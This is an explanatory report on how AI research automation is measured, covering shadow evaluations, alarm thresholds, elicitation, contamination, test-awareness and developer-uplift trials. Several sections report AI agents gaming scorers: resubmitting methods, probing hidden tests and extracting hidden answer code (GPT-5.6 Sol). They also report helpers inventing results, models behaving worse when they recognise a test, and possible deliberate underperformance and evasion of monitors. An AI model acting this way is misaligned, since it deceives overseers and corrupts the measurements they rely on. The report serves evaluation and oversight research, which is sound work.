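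A score makes up for several of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found. Even an agent with poor judgement can tell from a low score that a method has failed, and the leaderboard shows which approach to build on. In the shadow evaluations, agents received written reviews that mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and they gave both about equal weight. Chen and colleagues' agents also began each attempt in a fresh session and reread their instructions, which left less opportunity to drift. People had already made the difficult decisions about which behaviours mattered, how to measure them and what would count as harm to the model.

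Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better result by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented results.

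But the studies differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues counted the best of many short attempts, while each shadow evaluation produced one long paper. Beating an untested idea is also an easier standard than satisfying a NeurIPS reviewer. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a scoring program and once without, and have experts judge both results. If the agents succeeded only with the program, the missing score would be the likely cause of their failure without it.

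How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI research can be scored. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement. Someone who expects faster progress can reply that companies already choose measurable goals wherever possible, and that people could supply the few remaining judgements. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If it depends very little on such research, an agent could fail every shadow evaluation and still greatly speed up AI progress.

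Measurable goals have a further limit in safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing serious errors that nobody notices. The shadow evaluations partly avoid this problem by using questions that the reviewers have already studied in depth. A company that used agents on new questions would have no such reviewers.

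### What would count as a warning

A single accepted paper would be a weak signal because reviewers disagree so much. A rise in the share of papers that the original authors accept would be a clearer warning, provided that the agents work without help on the substance and the testers report every attempt. Suppose the true share for current agents is 10%, and testers want to notice if a new model raises it to 50%. The two rejections so far are too few to distinguish these rates reliably, because both papers would be rejected 81% of the time at a 10% acceptance rate (0.9²) and 25% of the time at a 50% rate (0.5²).

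With eight papers, testers could agree in advance to raise an alarm if the authors accept at least three. The chance of a false alarm at 10% is one minus the chance of zero, one or two acceptances:

1 − (0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ + 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶) ≈ 3.8%

At 50%, the same rule raises the alarm with probability 1 − (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or about 86%. The results for other numbers of papers are below.

| Papers | Acceptances needed for an alarm | False alarms if the true share is 10% | Alarms if the true share is 50% |
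|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 1% | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 4% | 86% |
| 12 | 4 | 3% | 93% |

Eight papers are therefore about the minimum, and only if testers already know that the old share was 10%. If they have to measure both shares, the standard approximation for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection gives

n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.1)² ≈ 13

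papers for each model, and methods designed for small samples require somewhat more.

Reviewer errors raise the number again. If reviewers give the wrong verdict on one paper in ten, a true share of 10% looks like 18%, and the eight-paper rule then gives a false alarm 16% of the time. Having a second expert review each paper would reduce this problem, as would having reviewers compare the agent's paper with a person's without knowing which is which.

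Model use for eight papers would cost only about $24,000 at the budget of the first study. The scarce resources are people to study the results and authors willing to share unpublished questions. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs from its first experiments. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that MINT Research plans a new evaluation every month or two. If each were a shadow evaluation of one paper, eight would take eight to 16 months, and several new models would probably appear in that time. Testers would do better to collect the questions first and run them all on one model as soon as it is available.

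If testers wait until half of the papers are accepted, the warning may also come too late. They could look for smaller changes in the same experiments, such as an agent that drops a failing approach and starts again, or a result that the original authors want to use in their own work. The collaborators in the first study gave the agents a median 60% chance of meeting a similar, more moderate standard, which was either a new and defensible answer or work that impressed the reviewer. Testers could also ask agents to design their own measure of success, then check the result against a hidden measure. An agent that reliably passed this check would no longer need people to turn a research question into a score.

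## When a test score understates or overstates ability

An early-warning test can miss a warning by giving a low score to a model that can automate research, or raise a false alarm by giving a high score to one that can't. Solving a task honestly shows that an agent can do it, but an agent that fails may have lacked the ability, the right tools or enough money, or it may not have tried. A high score misleads when the agent already knew the answer, tricked the scoring program, or was given a task easier than the work it was meant to represent.

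Correcting a score that understates ability can make it overstate ability instead. If testers forgive a failure that looks like a software fault, the score goes up, and METR warns that this overstates the model's ability if the failure was real.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means using tools, prompts, budget and training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) divides agents' failures into three kinds.

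- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers repair the fault and repeat the run, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to remove them on practice tasks, but any that appear in the final test count against the model.
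- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but an agent that never checks makes careless mistakes. Testers can treat these as spurious, or work on them in practice and then accept what remains.

Testers improve the agent on separate practice tasks so that they don't tune it to the test itself. They continue until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important ones if new kinds keep appearing. After the final test, somebody reads every run that fell short of the best score and writes down why. The testers then state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. A second team can check this by trying to raise it.

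Testers must judge whether a failure reflects a real limit of the model's ability, and a developer that wants a low score has a reason to say it does. METR therefore treats a significant drop in the score after testers exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. It described its guidelines as reasoned guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

### How much training and tools changed a score

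To measure these effects, METR (2024), in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, ran several versions of GPT-4 and several agent programs on 195 fairly easy tasks. With a simple agent program, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The same program succeeded on 30% after OpenAI's post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. This gain was about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

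METR's own improvements to the agent raised the score much less, from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR gave the agent better tools and prompts, and had a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The final version used about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for the same number of steps. Two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor choice of agent program can also lower a score.

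A larger token budget would have made little difference to METR's scores. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and scores had levelled off by then. This finding applies to short tasks, and the 19-day MirrorCode run suggests that it does not extend to long ones.

The experiment shows that testing a model before its post-training can hide most of its ability. It is weaker evidence that good tools add only a little after post-training, because METR could not retrain GPT-4 freely and left out many obvious techniques. On the other hand, METR chose tasks of middling difficulty, which makes differences between agents look larger. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, and today's agents work for far longer.

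Sometimes testers cannot tell how much ability they have missed. In September 2024, according to METR's *Research* page, OpenAI's o1-preview did not exceed the best public model on METR's tasks, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. A few changes to the agent software had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

### Adding a margin for later improvements

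A model can become more capable after a test without another large training run, because people build better tools for it or train it further. In an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR (2024) therefore recommends adjusting the measured score for improvements that could occur before the next test, and comparing the adjusted score with the threshold.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this margin, because the same improvement may add eight points on one set of tasks and two on another. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* measures it as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a new tool helps as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5.

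A developer can also apply a safety factor to the 50% time horizon. Suppose it wants a warning before agents can do month-long projects, or 167 hours of work. It expects the horizon to double before the next test and allows for another doubling from better tools, so it should raise the alarm at 167/4, or about 42 hours. That is above the 16-hour limit of Time Horizon 1.1, so a developer that used only this test would have to act before it could measure the level it cared about.

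In its protocol, METR also adopted a cautious rule that models with a horizon below one hour were unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after training with up to four times as much compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025 (by a somewhat different calculation), so the rule no longer applies to any leading model.

### Budgets, attempts and unreleased models

METR's protocol recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of human labour for the task. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $6,000 in human labour, so the agent should be able to spend at least $12,000 on each attempt.

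One attempt is rarely enough to measure an agent's ability. METR found large differences between repeated runs with the same agent and the same instructions. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five attempts in a row. Testers need 14 attempts to bring this chance below 5%, which could cost up to $168,000 for one 40-hour task.

METR's solution is to make the developer show that the model is below the threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers either rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. METR designed the whole procedure for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The budget is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a month is long if new models appear every few weeks.

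Even a perfect test gives a late warning if the developer has a better model in-house. METR's review at Anthropic in autumn 2026 covered three internal models that were better than any public one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Including unreleased models also raised the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, from 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, to 1.9 times in METR's report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the review took 11 weeks, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

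Companies may also have versions of a model specialised for one field. The LessWrong post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* prompted a discussion that included the complaint that companies do not seem to test such versions. For AI research, the relevant version is the one that the company's own researchers use, with the company's tools.

### Leaked solutions

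*Contamination* means that a model has seen a test's solutions in training. If the model passes every leaked task, its score is c + (1 − c)p, where c is the share of tasks that leaked and p is the share it would pass without having seen any solutions. With a fifth of the tasks leaked, a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 60%.

A high score alone does not show contamination. In its guidelines, METR asks for specific evidence before testers exclude a task, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that clearly doesn't understand the problem. Otherwise testers could discard tasks on which a new model had really improved, and miss a warning. METR investigated DeepSeek-V3's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that contamination did not explain it.

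A model may score higher on public tasks than on private ones because the public tasks leaked into its training data or because they are easier. To help tell which, testers can run an older model that was trained before the public tasks appeared. If the older model does equally well on both sets and the new model does much better on the public set, a leak is likely.

Prevention works better than detection, but each method has a drawback. The simplest is to keep tasks private, but outsiders then cannot check them for faults. METR's protocol uses public tasks for practice and private ones for the final score. The developer can also filter solutions out of its training data, but outside testers have to trust that it did so.

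Unpublished research can supply harder questions that no model has seen, as in the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues. But a question loses its value once the paper is public, so testers need new authors and reviewers for later models. Problems written after a model's training data ends are easier to find, and METR included some security exercises of this kind in its GPT-4 experiment. However, testers must time people on each new set. If three people attempt each of 20 eight-hour tasks at $150 an hour, this costs $72,000. Scores from different sets are also hard to compare, which is a serious drawback for a test meant to show a trend.

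### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the scorer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

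The estimate of the 50% time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. The table shows the result of each counting rule for this example and for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Rule for cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rule assumes |
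|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 6 (33%) | 11.3 hours | Without cheating, the agent would have failed every time |
| Discard | 2 of 3 (67%) | 71 hours | The agent is as likely to cheat when it could succeed honestly as when it could not |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | Without cheating, the agent would have succeeded every time |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense because the agent did not do the task, but it can understate ability, since the agent may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting these runs as successes can overstate ability. Discarding them can also make the score too high. If an agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded runs are mostly ones that would have failed.

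Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The lowest, 11.3 hours, has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the true value could be lower than the estimate because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. After discarding the cheating runs, METR had no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or almost six working years. The highest figure is far beyond the range of the test. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how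 often models cheat.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion was probably right, but the trend is a poor substitute for a measurement because an early-warning test is supposed to detect departures from the trend.

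The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR's guidelines allow this only if there is a clear bug, or if new human attempts show that the task has become much easier. Without this limit, a developer could dismiss inconvenient successes. Testers first have to find the cheating, usually with another model that reads the records of each run. METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled records from 21 models, to measure how reliable such monitors are. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to compare monitors, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

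Better instructions may reduce cheating, but misunderstanding is not its only cause. METR reported in June 2025 that models disavowed cheating when asked about it and showed that they knew users did not want it. Some newer models cheat much less. Across 25 scenarios, the testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate is reassuring if the monitors work, but METR warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection.

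### Tasks that are tidier than real work

An agent can earn a high score without cheating and still be unable to do the job. METR listed several ways its time-horizon tasks differ from real work, and Transformer quotes the list in its critique. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. An agent in a test can usually try again, but a researcher who starts the wrong training run may lose a week of computing time.

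Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that the goals of a real project may change and that people may disagree on whether the finished work is good. Testers instead choose tasks that a machine can mark, which Naam calls a selection bias. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not remove this bias. Expert reviews of real work and records of what agents complete inside companies can reveal it.

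### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used 19 behaviour tests and 36 ability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. Good conduct in a behaviour test is therefore weak evidence that a model tries its best in an ability test.

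Models can behave worse in a test they recognise than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Their behaviour seems to have depended most on what they thought the test measured. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they identified the aim correctly, compared with 23% when they assumed the opposite aim. The real cases only roughly matched the test cases, and the study measured behaviour, not ability. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

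A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens low scores as evidence about what it can do, because it may deliberately fail tasks it could solve. High scores are less affected, since recognising a test isn't enough to let a model solve a task honestly. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability to automate a certain kind of research, and that a model without this ability scores low 95% of the time. If a capable model would score low only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 10%. If a capable model would score low 40% of the time, because it might recognise the test and hold back, the same score reduces the probability only to about 30%.

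A developer that relies on a low score needs separate evidence that the model tried. METR's guidelines suggest training a model to hide its ability unless it sees a password, then running the whole evaluation without the password. If elicitation works, the score should not fall. METR did not make this check a firm requirement, and passing it shows only that the elicitation method can overcome one artificial kind of underperformance. Records of the model's reasoning also help, as long as the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. METR had access to these records for GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about the test environment.

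### Faults, checks and prices

| Fault | Effect on the score | Check | Price of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tools or software bugs | Too low | Read the failed runs and have a second team try to raise the score | Weeks of skilled work; METR planned a month and a few million dollars for a full evaluation |
| Small budget | Too low | Raise the budget until the score levels off, to at least twice the human cost | Up to $12,000 per attempt at a 40-hour task |
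| Too few attempts | Usually too low for rare successes | Repeat the runs until the confidence interval excludes the threshold | 14 attempts to rule out a 20% success rate on one task |
| A better model exists in-house | Too low | Test internal models with the company's own tools | Close access to the company, and limits on what testers can publish |
| The model does not try | Too low | Test the method on a password-locked model and read the model's reasoning | Extra training, and a second run of the whole evaluation |
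| Leaked solutions | Too high | Compare public tasks with private, unpublished or fresh ones | About $72,000 to time people on 20 new eight-hour tasks, and weaker comparisons over time |
| Exploited scorer | Too high if testers miss it, uncertain if they find it | Monitor every run, close the loophole and repeat the task | Monitoring, human review and new runs |
| Tasks tidier than real work | Too high | Have experts judge whole pieces of real work | Many hours of expert time per result, and few results |
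| The model recognises the test | Either way | Compare the test with similar cases from real use | Access to private usage records, and only a rough match between cases |

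## Measuring how much AI tools speed up human researchers

According to Infobae's report on what METR learned at Anthropic, AI was speeding up research there in October 2026 mainly by helping people, and much less by working alone. Tests of agents working alone do not capture this help, so researchers measure it separately, as uplift.

Randomised trials are the strongest method for measuring how much AI speeds up researchers, because chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough tasks, the two groups differ on average only in the use of AI, so a clear difference in time is the effect of AI. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't is misleading, because keen users may already be faster programmers or have easier work.

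An early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. All the programmers had to write the same small web server as quickly as possible. Using one task makes the comparison easy, but writing a small new program has little in common with changing a large project that a team has built over years.

### METR's trial of early 2025

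For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced open-source developers to choose 246 tasks from their own work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

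The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts a 38% reduction, according to the paper's original abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took about 119 minutes with AI, but the developers thought it took 80, so they believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84.

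The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and a reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at only 67% under weak prior assumptions. Results for individual developers were even less precise. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* gives one participant's personal interval as a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. He suggests that one cause of the slowdown was that he would look at social media while the AI worked and stay there long after it had finished, though he says he did this much less during the study. But even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points.

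The AI tools tested in this trial are now outdated. The best public models of early 2025 had time horizons of one to two hours. The developers also knew their projects so well that the tools may not have been much help to them. The trial is still important because METR knows of no other study that has compared measured and self-reported gains for the same people on the same measure.

### Why the follow-up broke down

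In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When METR (2026) published the results in February, the trial had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of them who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
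| 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. METR thinks AI probably sped up the developers more than these figures suggest, and it considers the new data unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from it.

Some developers, probably including those who benefited most from AI, refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. One participant said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

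Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, or by 26%. If she withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial compares 80 hours with 72 and finds a saving of only 10%. Some developers skewed the data in a similar way after the tasks had been randomly assigned, by not finishing those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

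Agents also made working time hard to record. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take two hours by hand. She starts an agent on each, switches between them, and finishes all three after three hours. If she records three hours for every task, AI appears to make each task take 50% longer, although it has halved her total time. METR considered this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks, but it will grow as more developers run several agents at once.

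Testers can improve the design, but each change has a drawback. A short trial with high pay would lose fewer people, but it could not include long projects. Giving developers fixed tasks would prevent them from withholding the ones they dread, but it would make the trial less realistic. Testers could also have each person use AI for every task or for none, which would prevent most of the selection of tasks. However, even fewer people would then agree to join the group without AI, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect.

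*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using records of how long people took on tasks before AI tools existed. Engineers would do the same tasks today with AI, so nobody would have to work without it. The tasks in METR's time-horizon suite already have such records. But models may have seen the solutions in training, and old tasks become less like current work over time.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

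People also choose different work when they have AI, so the question of how much AI helps has more than one correct answer. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures.

- **Uplift on old tasks** compares the time needed, without and with AI, for the work a person would do if there were no AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** compares the two times for the work she chooses now that she has AI.
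- **Uplift in value** compares how much her output is worth with AI and without it, when she can choose her tasks freely in both cases.

In METR's more extreme example, an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing documents and the other four writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. AI doesn't speed up writing documents but makes writing pull requests five times as fast.

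| Task | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per day without AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |

Her old tasks took eight hours and would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours with AI, so her uplift on them is 8/4.8, or 1.67. Her new tasks take eight hours and would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. METR assumes that the value of her work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. That value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of 2.24, and all three uplift figures are correct for the same engineer.

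The figure for old tasks is what Amdahl's law gives when AI does half of the work five times as fast. The figure for value depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Cunningham (2025) gives a general formula, in which w is the share of time that the faster tasks used to take, k is how many times faster they have become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

uplift in value = ((1 − w) + w × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

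With w = 0.5 and k = 5, σ = 0 gives Amdahl's 1.67, values of σ close to 1 give METR's 2.24, and σ = 2 gives 3. When σ = 2, the engineer would spend most of her day on pull requests, and her uplift on new tasks would be 4.33. Cunningham warns against relying on a constant σ when the time savings are this large. It is safer to observe how people shift their time as a task gets faster.

In METR's model, uplift in value always lies between the other two. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive this in *Formal Uplift* for a person who divides a fixed amount of time to produce the most value. The order can reverse when real people misjudge where AI helps them, or spend time on a tool because they expect to benefit later.

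Uplift on new tasks can be much larger than uplift in value when AI makes a task almost effortless. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for an interactive dashboard that would have taken her a week to build. Her uplift on that task is enormous, but she has gained little if the dashboard hardly matters to her project. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Value is the most relevant of the three measures for the pace of AI research, but it is also the hardest to observe, because somebody has to judge what the work was worth.

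### Asking people about value

METR (2026) used this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The survey included one question about speed and three that measured value in different ways. In one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, a team would need to replace them.

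The median answer for speed was 3, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected this order, which suggests that asking only about speed gives an inflated figure. On one value question, the median estimate of uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period as the 2025 estimate. The trial had different participants and measured time rather than value, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the later figures too.

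The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents were contacts of its staff. METR's employees reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their own gains in 2025.

METR then examined seven people who had claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It doubted two of the remaining claims and had too little information about the last two.

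Records of AI use do not depend on memory in the same way. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses transcripts, the saved sessions between a person and an agent, as an alternative to timing people who run several agents at once. Testers can estimate how long the work in each session would have taken a person without AI and compare this with the time the user spent. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff, according to METR, but sought only an upper bound on the gain. Transcripts contain the tasks people chose to give to AI, so they come closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, but they leave out work on which AI was no use.

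A calculation by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), which METR discusses, has a similar weakness. They found that people regularly used Claude for kinds of task that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times as fast. From this they calculated a productivity gain of about 17% (0.11 × ln 5). But people may pick the easy cases within each kind of work. A translator, for example, may use Claude for short paragraphs and still translate difficult contracts herself. If so, a fivefold speed-up of the tasks in the transcripts is compatible with almost no gain in value.

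### From 1.5 to 12 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its staff about their productivity, and the gains they report have risen steeply. In an early survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity boost. The table shows the later results.

| Model | Who answered | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | 2.5 times (mean), 2 times (median) |
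| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 employees | 4 times (median) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Employees using the model | About 6 times |
| Best internal model, autumn 2026 | Employees in informal polls | About 12 times (average) |

The answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, according to a comment on the Redwood Research post about these surveys. The median comes from Todd. With only 16 respondents and such a wide range, replacing one or two of them could have changed the mean considerably. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected to Anthropic relying mainly on this survey to judge the model's research ability after the model had reached the ceiling of the automated tests. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

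The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself thought the true gain for Mythos Preview was somewhat below 4, and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. The last figure comes from polls on Anthropic's Slack and was double what staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering them.

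### Greenblatt's objection and the later evidence

In his post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. On one straightforward reading, it would mean that Anthropic could lose all AI assistance and be just as well off if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely and, with low confidence, put the real figure at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

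The staff may instead have meant that last week's work would have taken them four weeks without AI. That is uplift on new tasks, which can be far higher than the gain in value. They may also have been thinking of a company with four times as many people, which Greenblatt values much less than having the same people work four times as fast. Anthropic had not published the exact question or said how long people spent on it, so outsiders could not tell which they meant.

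Greenblatt also found the figure hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other claims. By his estimate, about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. With his exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress

(2/3) × 4^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast, and a doubling takes an uplift of about 5.3. (Using the exponent alone gives a lower figure, about 3.5, because it leaves out the training runs.) Anthropic had written that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40. Either its staff had not measured the quantity in Greenblatt's formula, or the company was much closer to a doubling than it thought.

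METR concluded, with wide uncertainty, that by autumn the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace this year. Greenblatt's doubts about the fourfold figure may have been justified when he raised them, since the models kept improving after that, but his forecast for the year was too low.

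The later evidence does not confirm the polls either. If AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies an uplift of about 4, whereas an uplift of 12 would have made progress nearly three times as fast. But Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the implied uplift falls from 14 to 3 across that range. The overall pace of progress therefore doesn't establish how much faster individual researchers have become. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has access to the evidence the company removed from METR's report, also said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

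### Why uplift cannot detect automation

Even an accurate measurement of uplift would not show how much work AI does alone. Suppose researchers at two laboratories both have an uplift of 3. At the first, AI makes every task three times as fast, but a person steers it throughout, so the share of work automated is zero. At the second, agents complete two thirds of the work without help and people do the rest at their old speed, so the share is 67%. An early-warning test has to distinguish these laboratories because only the second can add agents without needing more people to steer them.

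Uplift also becomes harder to measure as AI automates a larger share of the work. Trials like METR's time people on work they still do. In the earlier example of a ten-day study, agents might now do nine of those days without the researcher. If she refuses to do that part by hand, she will submit only the remaining day of planning to a trial. That day takes equally long with and without AI, so the trial finds no uplift, even though she now spends a tenth as long on the study. METR's second trial already had a mild form of this problem.

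Testers could pay a researcher to do a whole ten-day study without AI. At $150 an hour, that would cost $12,000 for a single observation, and the price rises as agents take on longer projects. She would also get out of practice at working without AI, so her time would no longer show how fast researchers worked before these tools. Once agents do a whole project themselves, she spends no time on it, so dividing her time without AI by her time with it gives no meaningful result.

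### What uplift studies are still good for

Uplift studies are the most direct way to measure how much AI tools help individual researchers while people still do much of the work. They are also a check on benchmarks, since an agent can score well and still waste its user's time.

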